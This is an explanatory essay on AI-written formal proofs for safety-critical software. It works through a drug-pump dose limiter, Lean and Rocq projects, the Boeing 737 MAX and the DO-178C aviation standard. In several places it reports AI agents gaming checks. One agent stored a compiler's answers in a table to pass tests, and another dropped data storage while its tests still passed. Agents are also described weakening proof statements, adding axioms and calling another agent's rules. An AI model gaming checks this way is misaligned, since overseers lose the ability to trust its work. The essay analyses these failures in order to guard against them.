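At the start of the day the pump has given nothing and the total is zero, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true just before a request. If the pump gives the dose, the code has already checked that the new total is within the maximum, and the total and the amount given both increase by that dose. If the pump refuses, neither changes. Either way the invariant is still true afterwards. It therefore holds after the first request, then after the second, and so on for any number of requests.

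A checker that accounts for how the pump's processor does arithmetic might still reject this proof, and rightly so. If the processor stores numbers in 16 bits, the largest it can hold is 65,535, and bigger sums start again from zero. Suppose the maximum is 60,000 microlitres, the patient has had 55,000, and the next request is for 15,000. The sum should be 70,000, but the processor gets 4,464. That is below the maximum, so the pump gives the dose.

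The proof fails at the claim that the total and the amount given grow by the same dose. A person reading the code could easily have approved it. The programmer can fix the code by comparing the request with the maximum minus the total. That subtraction can't go below zero, because the invariant guarantees that the total is never above the maximum, and the proof then succeeds.

### Trusting the checker instead of the author

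In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, regardless of how the author found it. If an agent guesses wrong or invents a theorem that doesn't exist, the kernel rejects the proof. *Prediction*, a blog post by the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), concludes that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the agent has to try again whenever the checker rejects a proof. Tests don't give this protection. The agent that stored GCC's answers in a table passed 97% of the visible tests, but it could never have proved that its "compiler" translated every program correctly.

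Agents can still try to cheat without getting a false step past the kernel, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways. An agent can weaken the statement it has to prove, leave a gap marked with a placeholder, or add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The paper's system blocks all three by fixing the statement before the agent starts, refusing files with gaps, and allowing only axioms on an approved list.

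People don't always run these checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary checks on that code.

The kernel could also have a bug, so programmers have written several independent kernels in different languages (described in a June 2026 talk from the Lean project). Any disagreement between them exposes a mistake. The software around the kernel can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsense proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a flaw outside the kernel, although a list of the proof's axioms revealed the problem.

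### Proof assistants, proof languages and model checkers

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants. The author writes the proof, with some automatic help, and the kernel checks it. Proof assistants can handle very complicated statements, but the proofs are long and slow for people to write.

Some programming languages, such as Dafny, SPARK (based on Ada) and Verus (which works with Rust), have proof built in. The programmer writes conditions beside the code, such as what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. The tool turns these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, such as Z3. In simple cases the programmer doesn't have to write any proof.

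The disadvantage is that people have to trust the solver, a large program whose failures are hard to predict. According to the Lean project's talk, when people used Z3 to verify whole programs, minor edits to the code broke the proofs.

A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. For the pump, it could try every order of button presses, blockages and power cuts, and look for one that leaves the motor running during an alarm. If it finds one, it prints the events that led there, which helps whoever has to fix the fault. But the model has to be small enough to explore, and somebody has to show that the real code behaves like the model.

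### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The best-known proof of a working program is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Kleppmann reports that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, proving the software for a pump with 50,000 lines of code would take about 115 person-years, while one person could read the same code in 250 hours.

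CompCert, a C compiler, was another early success. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it showed that people could prove a realistic compiler correct, including the steps that make programs run faster. The work took specialists several person-years. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind. He adds that even makers of medical devices and aircraft seldom use formal methods.

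### How AI changed the cost

At first AI only made the experts faster. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how an expert at Galois, a formal methods company, was surprised that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though the expert still had to act as its "project manager". Later the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to help verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts, but he still had to supply the new ideas. According to the Lean project's talk, the work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

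By July 2026, some projects could do without a proof expert. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 whole lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, and let it choose its own approach. It proved all 318 lemmas in one Rocq project without needing help from a Rocq expert. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of them.

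The AI-written version of zlib, the compression library, shows what such a proof can achieve for a useful program. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had an ordinary version of Claude write it with little human guidance. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes four steps. Claude wrote a clear version of zlib in Lean, ran the library's existing tests on it, and proved theorems about it. The fourth step, unfinished at the time, was to write a faster version and prove that it behaved the same way as the first.

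The main theorem is that if the program compresses data and then decompresses the result, it always gets back the original data exactly, at every compression level. The first version covered only data smaller than a gigabyte, a limit Claude chose to make the proof easier. By June, users of the program could set the limit themselves. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is smaller or that other programs can read it, so the tests were still useful.

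The programmer Adam Langley did something similar on a smaller scale in July, as he describes in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). Langley wrote a decoder in Lean for a newer compression format, Zstandard. The decoder relies on a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and determines which states can come next. The format's published description gives three examples of correct tables. Langley used these as tests, and also had language models prove that whenever the code produces a table:

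- the table has the right size
- each symbol has the right number of states
- every step leads to a state that exists
- for any symbol and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead there

A fast decoder depends on these facts, but in most languages a programmer could only write them in a comment and hope colleagues read it. The proofs took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code because Langley's style made it hard to reason about. The decoder also ran ten times slower than the standard one, which might not matter in a pump but would in a web server.

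### Proofs of millions of lines

The largest Lean proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of his proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says people gave mathematical guidance only through occasional instructions about what to do next. The agents generated about six billion tokens, which are short pieces of text.

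Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which and let them search for results they had already proved. Large programs need the same kind of organisation, so the result is encouraging for software. But the agents were proving a one-line statement that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries, and there is no comparable statement of what a drug pump should do.

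Two months later Anthropic applied the approach to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

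A proof of this kind would have ruled out Heartbleed but, like fuzzing, it would not show that a pump gives the right dose. For one library, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for its format. That is closer to the proof a pump needs, but somebody would first have to write a standard for the pump.

A proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions ran to about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. That is even more proof relative to the program's size than seL4 needed, but no person had to write it and nobody has to read it.

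AI provers can now solve nearly all the problems in older benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues built a system with Claude Fable 5 that proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks in one set of program-verification problems and 597 of 600 in another. They then made harder problems. An agent wrote Rust programs for common programming exercises, a tool translated the programs into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%) within 30 minutes each.

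Much of the extra difficulty comes from details such as the 16-bit sum in the pump. Some statements in the collection are deliberately false, so the other 47% may not all be failures. But the exercises were simple in one important way, because each program takes an input, returns an answer and stops, whereas a pump has to remember what it has already given.

### Checking Java through models that the developer never reads

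All these proofs require somebody to work with a proof language, which few makers of safety-critical products do. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE to avoid that requirement. The developer and the language model work in Java, and FORGE does the formal verification in the background.

FORGE works in seven phases, starting from a list of numbered requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 uses these to write the Java in five stages, beginning with the overall structure. FORGE parses the Java, converts it into a state machine (a diagram of the system's modes and the events that move it between them), and generates input for three verification tools. Dafny checks what each change of mode requires and guarantees. FDR4, a model checker, checks whether the system can get stuck or loop forever without responding. Isabelle proves that certain facts hold in every state and that every mode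 has a way forward. FORGE translates any failure into instructions for correcting the Java, and Claude tries again.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The smallest controller had 23 requirements and 221 lines of Java, and the largest had 81 requirements and 618 lines. They ran each case five times, and all 15 runs passed every check after two or three attempts. The checks took about one to 15 minutes per run.

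None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed. That comparison is a little unfair because those runs allowed no corrections. In a fairer comparison, Claude could fix compilation and translation errors but could not see the results of the formal checks. All 15 of those runs ended with code that failed at least one check. In eight of them, only one of the three tools found the remaining problem, so a team that dropped either Dafny or Isabelle would have accepted faulty results.

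FORGE accepts only a restricted form of Java, in which each controller must be a single function of nested "if" statements. This is a small burden for an industry used to MISRA C. A more serious limit is that nobody has proved that the translation from Java to the models preserves the code's meaning. If it doesn't, the tools may verify a different program from the one in the robot. Wei and colleagues describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

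Another concern is that FORGE generates Dafny's conditions from the Java itself, so if Claude wrote the wrong stopping distance, the conditions would probably contain the same wrong distance. FORGE can detect when no code implements a requirement, but not when the code implements it wrongly. A developer is also meant to read the Java, and in normal use reviews each of the five stages before the next begins.

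### Proving control rules for a steel mill

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs to control a simulated steel mill. The mill passes a hot slab between rollers until it reaches the right thickness. Before each pass, the program decides how far to squeeze the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 programs: they never roll the steel thinner than the target, never squeeze it by more than the limit for one pass, and never specify a negative squeeze. The full audit, which also included tests, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, less time than a person needs to read one line.

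But the best program got stuck on some new jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres and got it to 5.400015 millimetres. The mill allowed a squeeze of up to 3.4 millimetres, just short of the remaining 3.400015, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a squeeze of half a millimetre. The mill ignored any squeeze below one millimetre, and the program repeated the same request until the simulation ended.

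All three proofs were still valid, because none of the properties required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues note that a one-line specification would have caught the fault. A stall in a steel mill wastes time, but a stalled drug pump could leave a patient without a drug they need.

The audit tool had faults of its own. An early version used out-of-date values where it couldn't translate the code, which led Z3 to "prove" a fourth property for 63 programs. Siboni and colleagues found and fixed this error, but it shows that a proof is reliable only if the software that turns the code into mathematics is reliable too.

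### The case that proof will become normal

Kleppmann argues that most companies avoided proofs because bugs cost them less than proofs would have, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs cheaper, and it produces more code than people can review. Kleppmann would therefore prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. He expects people to stop looking at the code, as they already have with a compiler's output.

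Martin made the same comparison with compilers to defend using code that no one has read, and critics replied that an agent has to guess what an inexact request means. Kleppmann's version is stronger because a formal specification is exact and the proof shows that the agent's code meets it. The comparison still fails for anything the specification leaves out.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, goes further in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He argues that writing a specification is easier than writing fast code, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. He also expects proven parts to fit together safely, because each comes with an exact account of what it needs and guarantees. Lorica (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that de Moura is a vice president at Amazon Web Services and chief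 architect of the nonprofit behind Lean, so he has a stake in this approach.

De Moura also thinks proofs could speed up development. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. If the agent had to prove that the database stored everything, a team could let it try any shortcut. Proofs also help when an agent rewrites unread code. Human reviewers would have to start reading again, but the agent can produce a new proof against the same specification.

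Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, and events have so far supported him. Even Keles (2026), who doubts how much a proof guarantees, accepts in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this has happened.

### Which programs people can specify

Proofs don't help with a program that nobody can specify, however easy they are to produce. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the published successes support their view. Compression has a public standard and an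 obvious test of success, and de Moura concedes that zlib, a compression library, is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

The drug pump falls in between. Its makers could specify the dose limiter in a few lines, but they would find it much harder to specify that a tired nurse will read the screen correctly or that an alarm is loud enough for a busy ward. If the processor keeps the limiter separate from the rest of the software, they could prove that the limiter and the barrier around it are correct, and use other evidence for the screen.

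### Whether industry's tools can support it

Wei and colleagues object that safety-critical companies work in C, C++ and Java and can't move to Dafny or Lean without abandoning tools they already use for testing and certification. They add that models are trained on little code in proof languages, though this matters less now that general-purpose models write Lean well.

There are ways round the language problem. Aeneas translates Rust into Lean, and Microsoft is using it to verify a cryptographic library while its engineers keep writing ordinary Rust. Anthropic's team avoided the source language by proving properties of the compiled machine instructions. The seL4 proof was about C code, so verifying C is possible too. A pump maker may have more trouble persuading a regulator to accept the proof in place of other evidence.

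Large programs are still hard to prove correct. According to the Lean project's talk, the usual methods for proving programs in Lean slow down disproportionately as the program grows. Lean's developers have built a faster method, partly because they and the messaging service Signal want to verify Signal's software, and doing so with the usual methods would have been "too slow and painful". Langley also wonders whether the work of proving large systems will grow too fast, since changing one guarantee can affect every part of the program that relies on it. The dose limiter is small enough to avoid this problem, but a hospital's whole records system may not be.

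## What a proof of correctness does not cover

A drug pump can harm a patient even if its dose limiter has been proved correct. The specification may omit something important or require the wrong thing. Software outside the proof may fail, or the equipment may not behave as the proof assumes.

### Specifications that leave something out

The proof for the pump showed that the total dose in a day never exceeds the maximum. A pump that never delivers any drug also satisfies that specification. An engineer could repair it in steps, but each version would still allow something harmful:

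| Specification | What a pump that meets it could still do |
|---|---|
| 1. The total given in a day never exceeds the maximum. | Refuse every request |
| 2. As 1, and the pump gives every requested dose that fits within the maximum. | Give the dose six hours late |
| 3. As 2, and each dose starts within five seconds of the request. | Give the whole day's maximum in a few minutes if the patient keeps pressing the button |
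| 4. As 3, but the pump refuses any request within ten minutes of the last dose. | Give one day's maximum late in the evening and the next day's soon after midnight |
| 5. As 4, but the maximum applies to every period of 24 hours. | Apply an adult's maximum to an infant |

A proof checker would accept a valid proof against any of these versions, and its output would not show that the first is worse than the fifth. To find the gaps, somebody has to think about the patients, for example about how long they can wait for pain relief.

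Experts also write specifications with gaps. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. One of them, IronFleet, had code to discard duplicate requests, which networks sometimes produce. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap and did not count protection against duplicates as part of their guarantee. A hospital that sent dose requests to its pumps over a network would probably have assumed that the guarantee included this protection, and without it a patient could receive the same dose twice.

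Sometimes nobody can write down the property that people want. Programmers have proved the correctness of several versions of "leftpad", a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) reports that the Lean version adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with marks around it, because it counts the marks as extra characters. Users care about the width on the screen, which is hard to specify because it may depend on the font, and the core Unicode standard for representing text is 1,243 pages long.

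### The Boeing 737 MAX

The flight software in the Boeing 737 MAX seems to have done what its designers asked in two crashes that killed 346 people. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff.

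The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, lists three faults in the design of MCAS:

- It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
- If the reading stayed high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots released the switch they were using to correct it.
- It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, however far it had already moved.

This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing's corrected software uses both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and stops while the pilots still have enough control.

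A proof that the original MCAS code met its requirements could have been valid. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA and the regulators of ten countries and regions, uses MCAS as an example of the risk of errors in requirements and design. It found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that the crews faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

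A proof might have exposed one related fault. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Here the software did not do what Boeing intended, so any attempt to prove that it always gave the warning would have failed.

Reading the code might have corrected a mistaken belief about MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another employee asked what happened if the sensor data was faulty. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately", which was wrong. Anyone who looked for that check in the code should have found it missing.

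But Boeing already had other warnings. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". The day after the mistaken reply in 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, unless a pilot fighting MCAS gradually ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Someone reading the code could have spotted the missing check, but would also have needed to know how pilots behave and to persuade Boeing to act.

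### Missing requirements in spacecraft

Engineers testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft found 209 software errors that could have had serious or catastrophic effects. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises a 1993 study in which Robyn Lutz traced these errors to their causes. Most types occurred mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of those safety-related cases the requirement was missing. Lutz found that less dangerous errors more often came from the design. Lutz and Mikulski add in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004) that engineers continue to discover requirements after a spacecraft is in use.

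A later NASA study, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classified 55 incidents in which software failed in operation between 1962 and 2023, nearly all of them in aerospace. In 40% of them, extra code could have prevented the problem, but it was missing, usually because nobody had anticipated the situation. Fewer than a fifth were ordinary programming errors.

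These figures may understate how many accidents proofs would prevent when nobody reviews the code. The software had presumably gone through review and testing, which would have removed many programming errors before launch. A team that stops reading code needs another way to remove them, and proofs are good at that. One of the programming errors on Prokop's list, in a hospital infusion pump, led to 55 injuries and a death.

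Prokop's categories involve judgement. She puts the 737 MAX among the problems nobody could reasonably have known about in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the question raised in 2015 about single-sensor failure.

### Software outside the proof

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold for the running software, such as the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware. A product may also contain code that nobody tried to prove correct.

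The AI-written version of zlib, the compression library, had faults in both places. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, a programmer had a Claude agent attack it with fuzzers, after first removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs.

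The fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code, probably in part because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. They did find a crash in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader used the size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory.

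The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was close to the largest number the processor could hold, the sum started again from zero, like the 16-bit total in the pump. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes for data that might be far larger, and the excess could overwrite other memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 released by then.

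Earlier studies of verified software found a similar pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including several that companies use for safety-critical devices, sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. In CompCert, the verified compiler, the wrong code came from parts without proofs. The study, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), calls it "striking" that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs found in all the other compilers.

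Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three systems they studied. They found 16, but none in the proven protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their data consistent. Eleven were in or around the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One system deleted its old saved data before it had safely written the new data, so a crash between the two steps lost both. If a drug pump saved its running total this way, a power cut could erase its record of how much the patient had already received.

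One of the crashes occurred in code generated from a verified function. The proof did not cover running out of memory, and the function used up its available memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The specifications and connecting code where these bugs occurred were usually only a few hundred lines long, while the three systems ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines. A pump maker could therefore ask people to read the connecting code closely, even if they read nothing else. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, although they designed it after finding the bugs.

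Faults in compilers and other tools seem to cause few accidents. Prokop attributed none of the 55 incidents to them. A team still worried about such faults can prove properties of the compiled machine instructions, as Anthropic did, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

### A false proof that Lean appeared to accept

In September 2026, Trail of Bits published a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depended on a mismatch in Lean between a function's logical definition and its compiled version. The function extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition correctly gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text.

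Lean could use ordinary reasoning to prove that the piece was empty, and run the compiled code to prove that it was not. That contradiction could then be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The false proof relied on an optional command, `native_decide`, not on a fault in Lean's kernel. The command makes Lean accept the result of running compiled code as a proof. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean records it as an extra axiom. Anyone can detect such a proof with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A pump maker could have its build system run this check on every theorem and reject any that depends on such an axiom.

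Trail of Bits found the fault while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6, and the Lean team fixed it within five days. Computer Things describes faults in the checking software as far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. They may matter more when agents write the proofs, because an agent trying to get a proof accepted can search for such faults much more persistently than a person would.

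### Timing, hardware and sensors

A proof about software relies on assumptions about the machine that runs it. Computer Things lists several, including that there is enough memory, that no other program changes the data, and that the hardware works. These may stop being true long after release, for example when a manufacturer replaces a discontinued processor.

The pump's software calculates the dose by counting the turns of a motor, not by measuring the drug entering the vein. If a nurse fits a syringe of the wrong width, the dose will be wrong even though the count is right and the proof is valid. A proof that the pump calculates the right rate also doesn't normally show how long the calculation takes, so timing needs separate evidence.

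Engineers can avoid some of these assumptions. Instead of assuming that a sensor is accurate, they can try to prove that the system stays safe whatever the sensor reports. Attempting this for MCAS would have been valuable, because the proof would have failed. A single bad reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that a repairer had calibrated wrongly. But someone has to ask for that proof, and an engineer who believes that MCAS shuts down when its data is faulty may see no need for it.

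Assumptions that contradict each other are especially dangerous. Suppose one assumption is that the maximum dose is above zero and another, added by mistake, is that it is zero. No situation satisfies both, so the checker will accept a proof that any program at all is safe.

### Reading the specification instead of the code

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that people should check the statement and leave the proof to the machine. They still have to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

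How much reading a proof saves depends on how much its specification covers. The main theorem about zlib is a few lines long, but it proves only that decompression recovers the original data. The specification for the seL4 microkernel describes everything the kernel does, and is about 4,900 lines long for 8,700 lines of C. The largest robot controller in the FORGE study had about one requirement for every eight lines of Java.

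At seL4's ratio of specification to code, a pump with 50,000 lines of code would have a specification of about 28,000 lines. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 140 hours to read the specification, compared with 250 for the code, though mathematical notation may well take longer to read. The saving is greater when an agent rewrites the program, because nobody has to read the specification again unless it has changed.

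Readers can also miss mistakes in short specifications. One of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied included a sample photo-sharing program. The program was supposed to check that if a user could see a post, the photo was there too. Instead of testing for the photo, the check tested for the post a second time, so it could never fail, and correcting it took a one-word change. In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali's team, programmers recognised incorrect assertions only about half the time, so a pump maker can't assume that its staff would notice such a mistake.

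### Testing specifications written by AI

Agents can write both code and specifications, and a poor specification may still pass verification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example for a function that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The AI-written specification allowed a small letter to become any capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. It didn't define what should happen to a capital letter, and it excluded valid inputs such as "+". A verification tool accepted it without errors because the code met all its requirements.

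Mutation testing, which usually checks a program's tests by planting faults in its code, can also expose specifications that are too weak. A planted fault should make the proof fail. If the program still passes verification, the specification may not cover the behaviour that the fault changed. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) built a tool that plants 40 kinds of fault and ran it on 794 real Dafny programs. They examined some of the undetected faults by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A person still has to examine undetected faults, because some planted changes make no difference to what a program does.

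Another method is to test whether the specification rejects wrong outputs. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to generate plausible wrong outputs and scores a specification by the share it rejects. For the pump, one wrong output might be a dose of zero in response to the first valid request of the day. The first specification in the table would accept this output, which would reveal the problem.

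*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses tests with known correct answers to check a specification. A verifier tries to prove, from the specification alone, that each test must have its expected result. The proof fails if the specification also allows other results. This method avoids having to invent good faults, but it checks the specification only for the situations in the tests.

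A team could also have two agents interpret the same text separately. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent turns written eligibility rules into a specification and another writes a program to apply them. If the program satisfies the specification, the agents have apparently interpreted the rules the same way. But the second agent can cheat by having its program call the first agent's formal rules, so the researchers search for cases where this happens and exclude them. Two agents may also misread the rules in the same way, as AI reviewers may.

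All these methods check a specification against code, tests or written rules, any of which can be wrong. A complete specification of the original MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and issued repeated commands, could have passed every check.

Someone who knows the ward therefore has to judge what the specification allows, and that person may be unable to read formal notation. *Intent Formalization* (2026) proposes starting with the points where a request is most ambiguous. An agent could turn each one into a concrete question for the pharmacist, such as whether a patient who received the full daily maximum by 11 p.m. may have more at 1 a.m. The pharmacist could answer that without reading code, but the question would come up only if the agent had recognised that "daily" was ambiguous.

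## Aviation: certified software and qualified tools

Evidence about unread code is of little use in an aircraft unless regulators accept it. Regulators judge such evidence mostly against one standard, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) calls it the primary document by which authorities approve commercial aircraft software. Pothon co-chaired the group that worked on the standard's rules for tools. The standard is formally optional, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable way to comply with the regulations but not the only one. However, a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

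### Levels A to E

Before anyone writes the software, engineers work out how its failure could affect the aircraft. The worst possible effect sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the company has to meet.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
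| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

For Level A software, the company has to meet the objectives and keep evidence that it did. It doesn't have to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, which Butler and Finelli found that testing could not show. That target applies to the aircraft system that includes the software.

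An aircraft can carry software of several levels, so the company must also keep the parts from interfering with each other. According to AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024), a component that takes data from a lower-level one needs protection against bad values. Aviation therefore already has a documented reason for checking some parts less and a barrier around the parts that matter most, both of which selective reading of OpenSSL would have lacked.

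### Whether a person has to read the code

Six of the objectives concern the source code itself. The company has to show that the code:

1. does what the low-level requirements say
2. matches the planned architecture, including how data and control pass between components
3. contains nothing that would prevent people from verifying it
4. follows the project's coding standards
5. can be traced to the low-level requirements
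6. is accurate and consistent, with no faults such as arithmetic overflow or unset variables

All six apply at Levels A and B, all but the third apply at Level C, and none apply at Level D. A company can therefore already fly Level D software whose code no person has read, provided it tests the program against its high-level requirements and meets the other objectives. The FAA also does not count Level D source code as part of the approved design.

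At the higher levels, DO-178C still requires the company to meet the objectives, but it doesn't require a person to read every line. It allows both reviews and analyses, and does not prescribe a method for either. AdaCore explains that a review is a qualitative assessment, often by someone with a checklist, while an analysis gives repeatable evidence. A proof that the code meets its low-level requirements is an analysis, and it could meet the first objective without anyone reading the code.

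In practice, companies rely heavily on human reviewers. DO-178C has 31 objectives for reviews and analyses, which cover requirements, design and tests as well as code. AdaCore estimates that a conventional project meets at least 29 of them by review, even if it uses one tool to check coding rules and another to look for errors in the code. AdaCore sells tools that would reduce this number, but the estimate fits a project whose requirements are written in ordinary English, since most tools can't compare English with code.

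### Independence when an agent is the author

At Level A, 16 of the 31 review and analysis objectives require independence, and at Level B seven do. Three of the six source-code objectives require it at Level A: compliance with the low-level requirements, compliance with the architecture, and accuracy. Of these three, only compliance with the low-level requirements also requires it at Level B.

DO-178C defines independent verification as verification by someone other than the item's developer, and it allows a tool to do the equivalent of the verifier's work. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another toolmaker, LDRA, summarises the official reason for independence, which is to prevent one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. The verifier can work for the same company as the developer and even report to the same manager, but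 the person who writes the code can't also write the tests of its low-level requirements.

The rule is awkward to apply to agents because it assumes that a person wrote the code. Any misunderstanding may have started with how an engineer explained the requirement to the agent, even if that engineer seems independent because they wrote none of the code. It would be safer to count the engineer as a developer and have someone else do the review.

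Having one copy of a model write the code and another write the tests is worse, since both copies are likely to misread a requirement in the same way. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a generated test with no independence from the code it tests, which converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test looks valid, but it gets its expected answer by calling the same code, so it can never fail.

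### What it takes to qualify a tool

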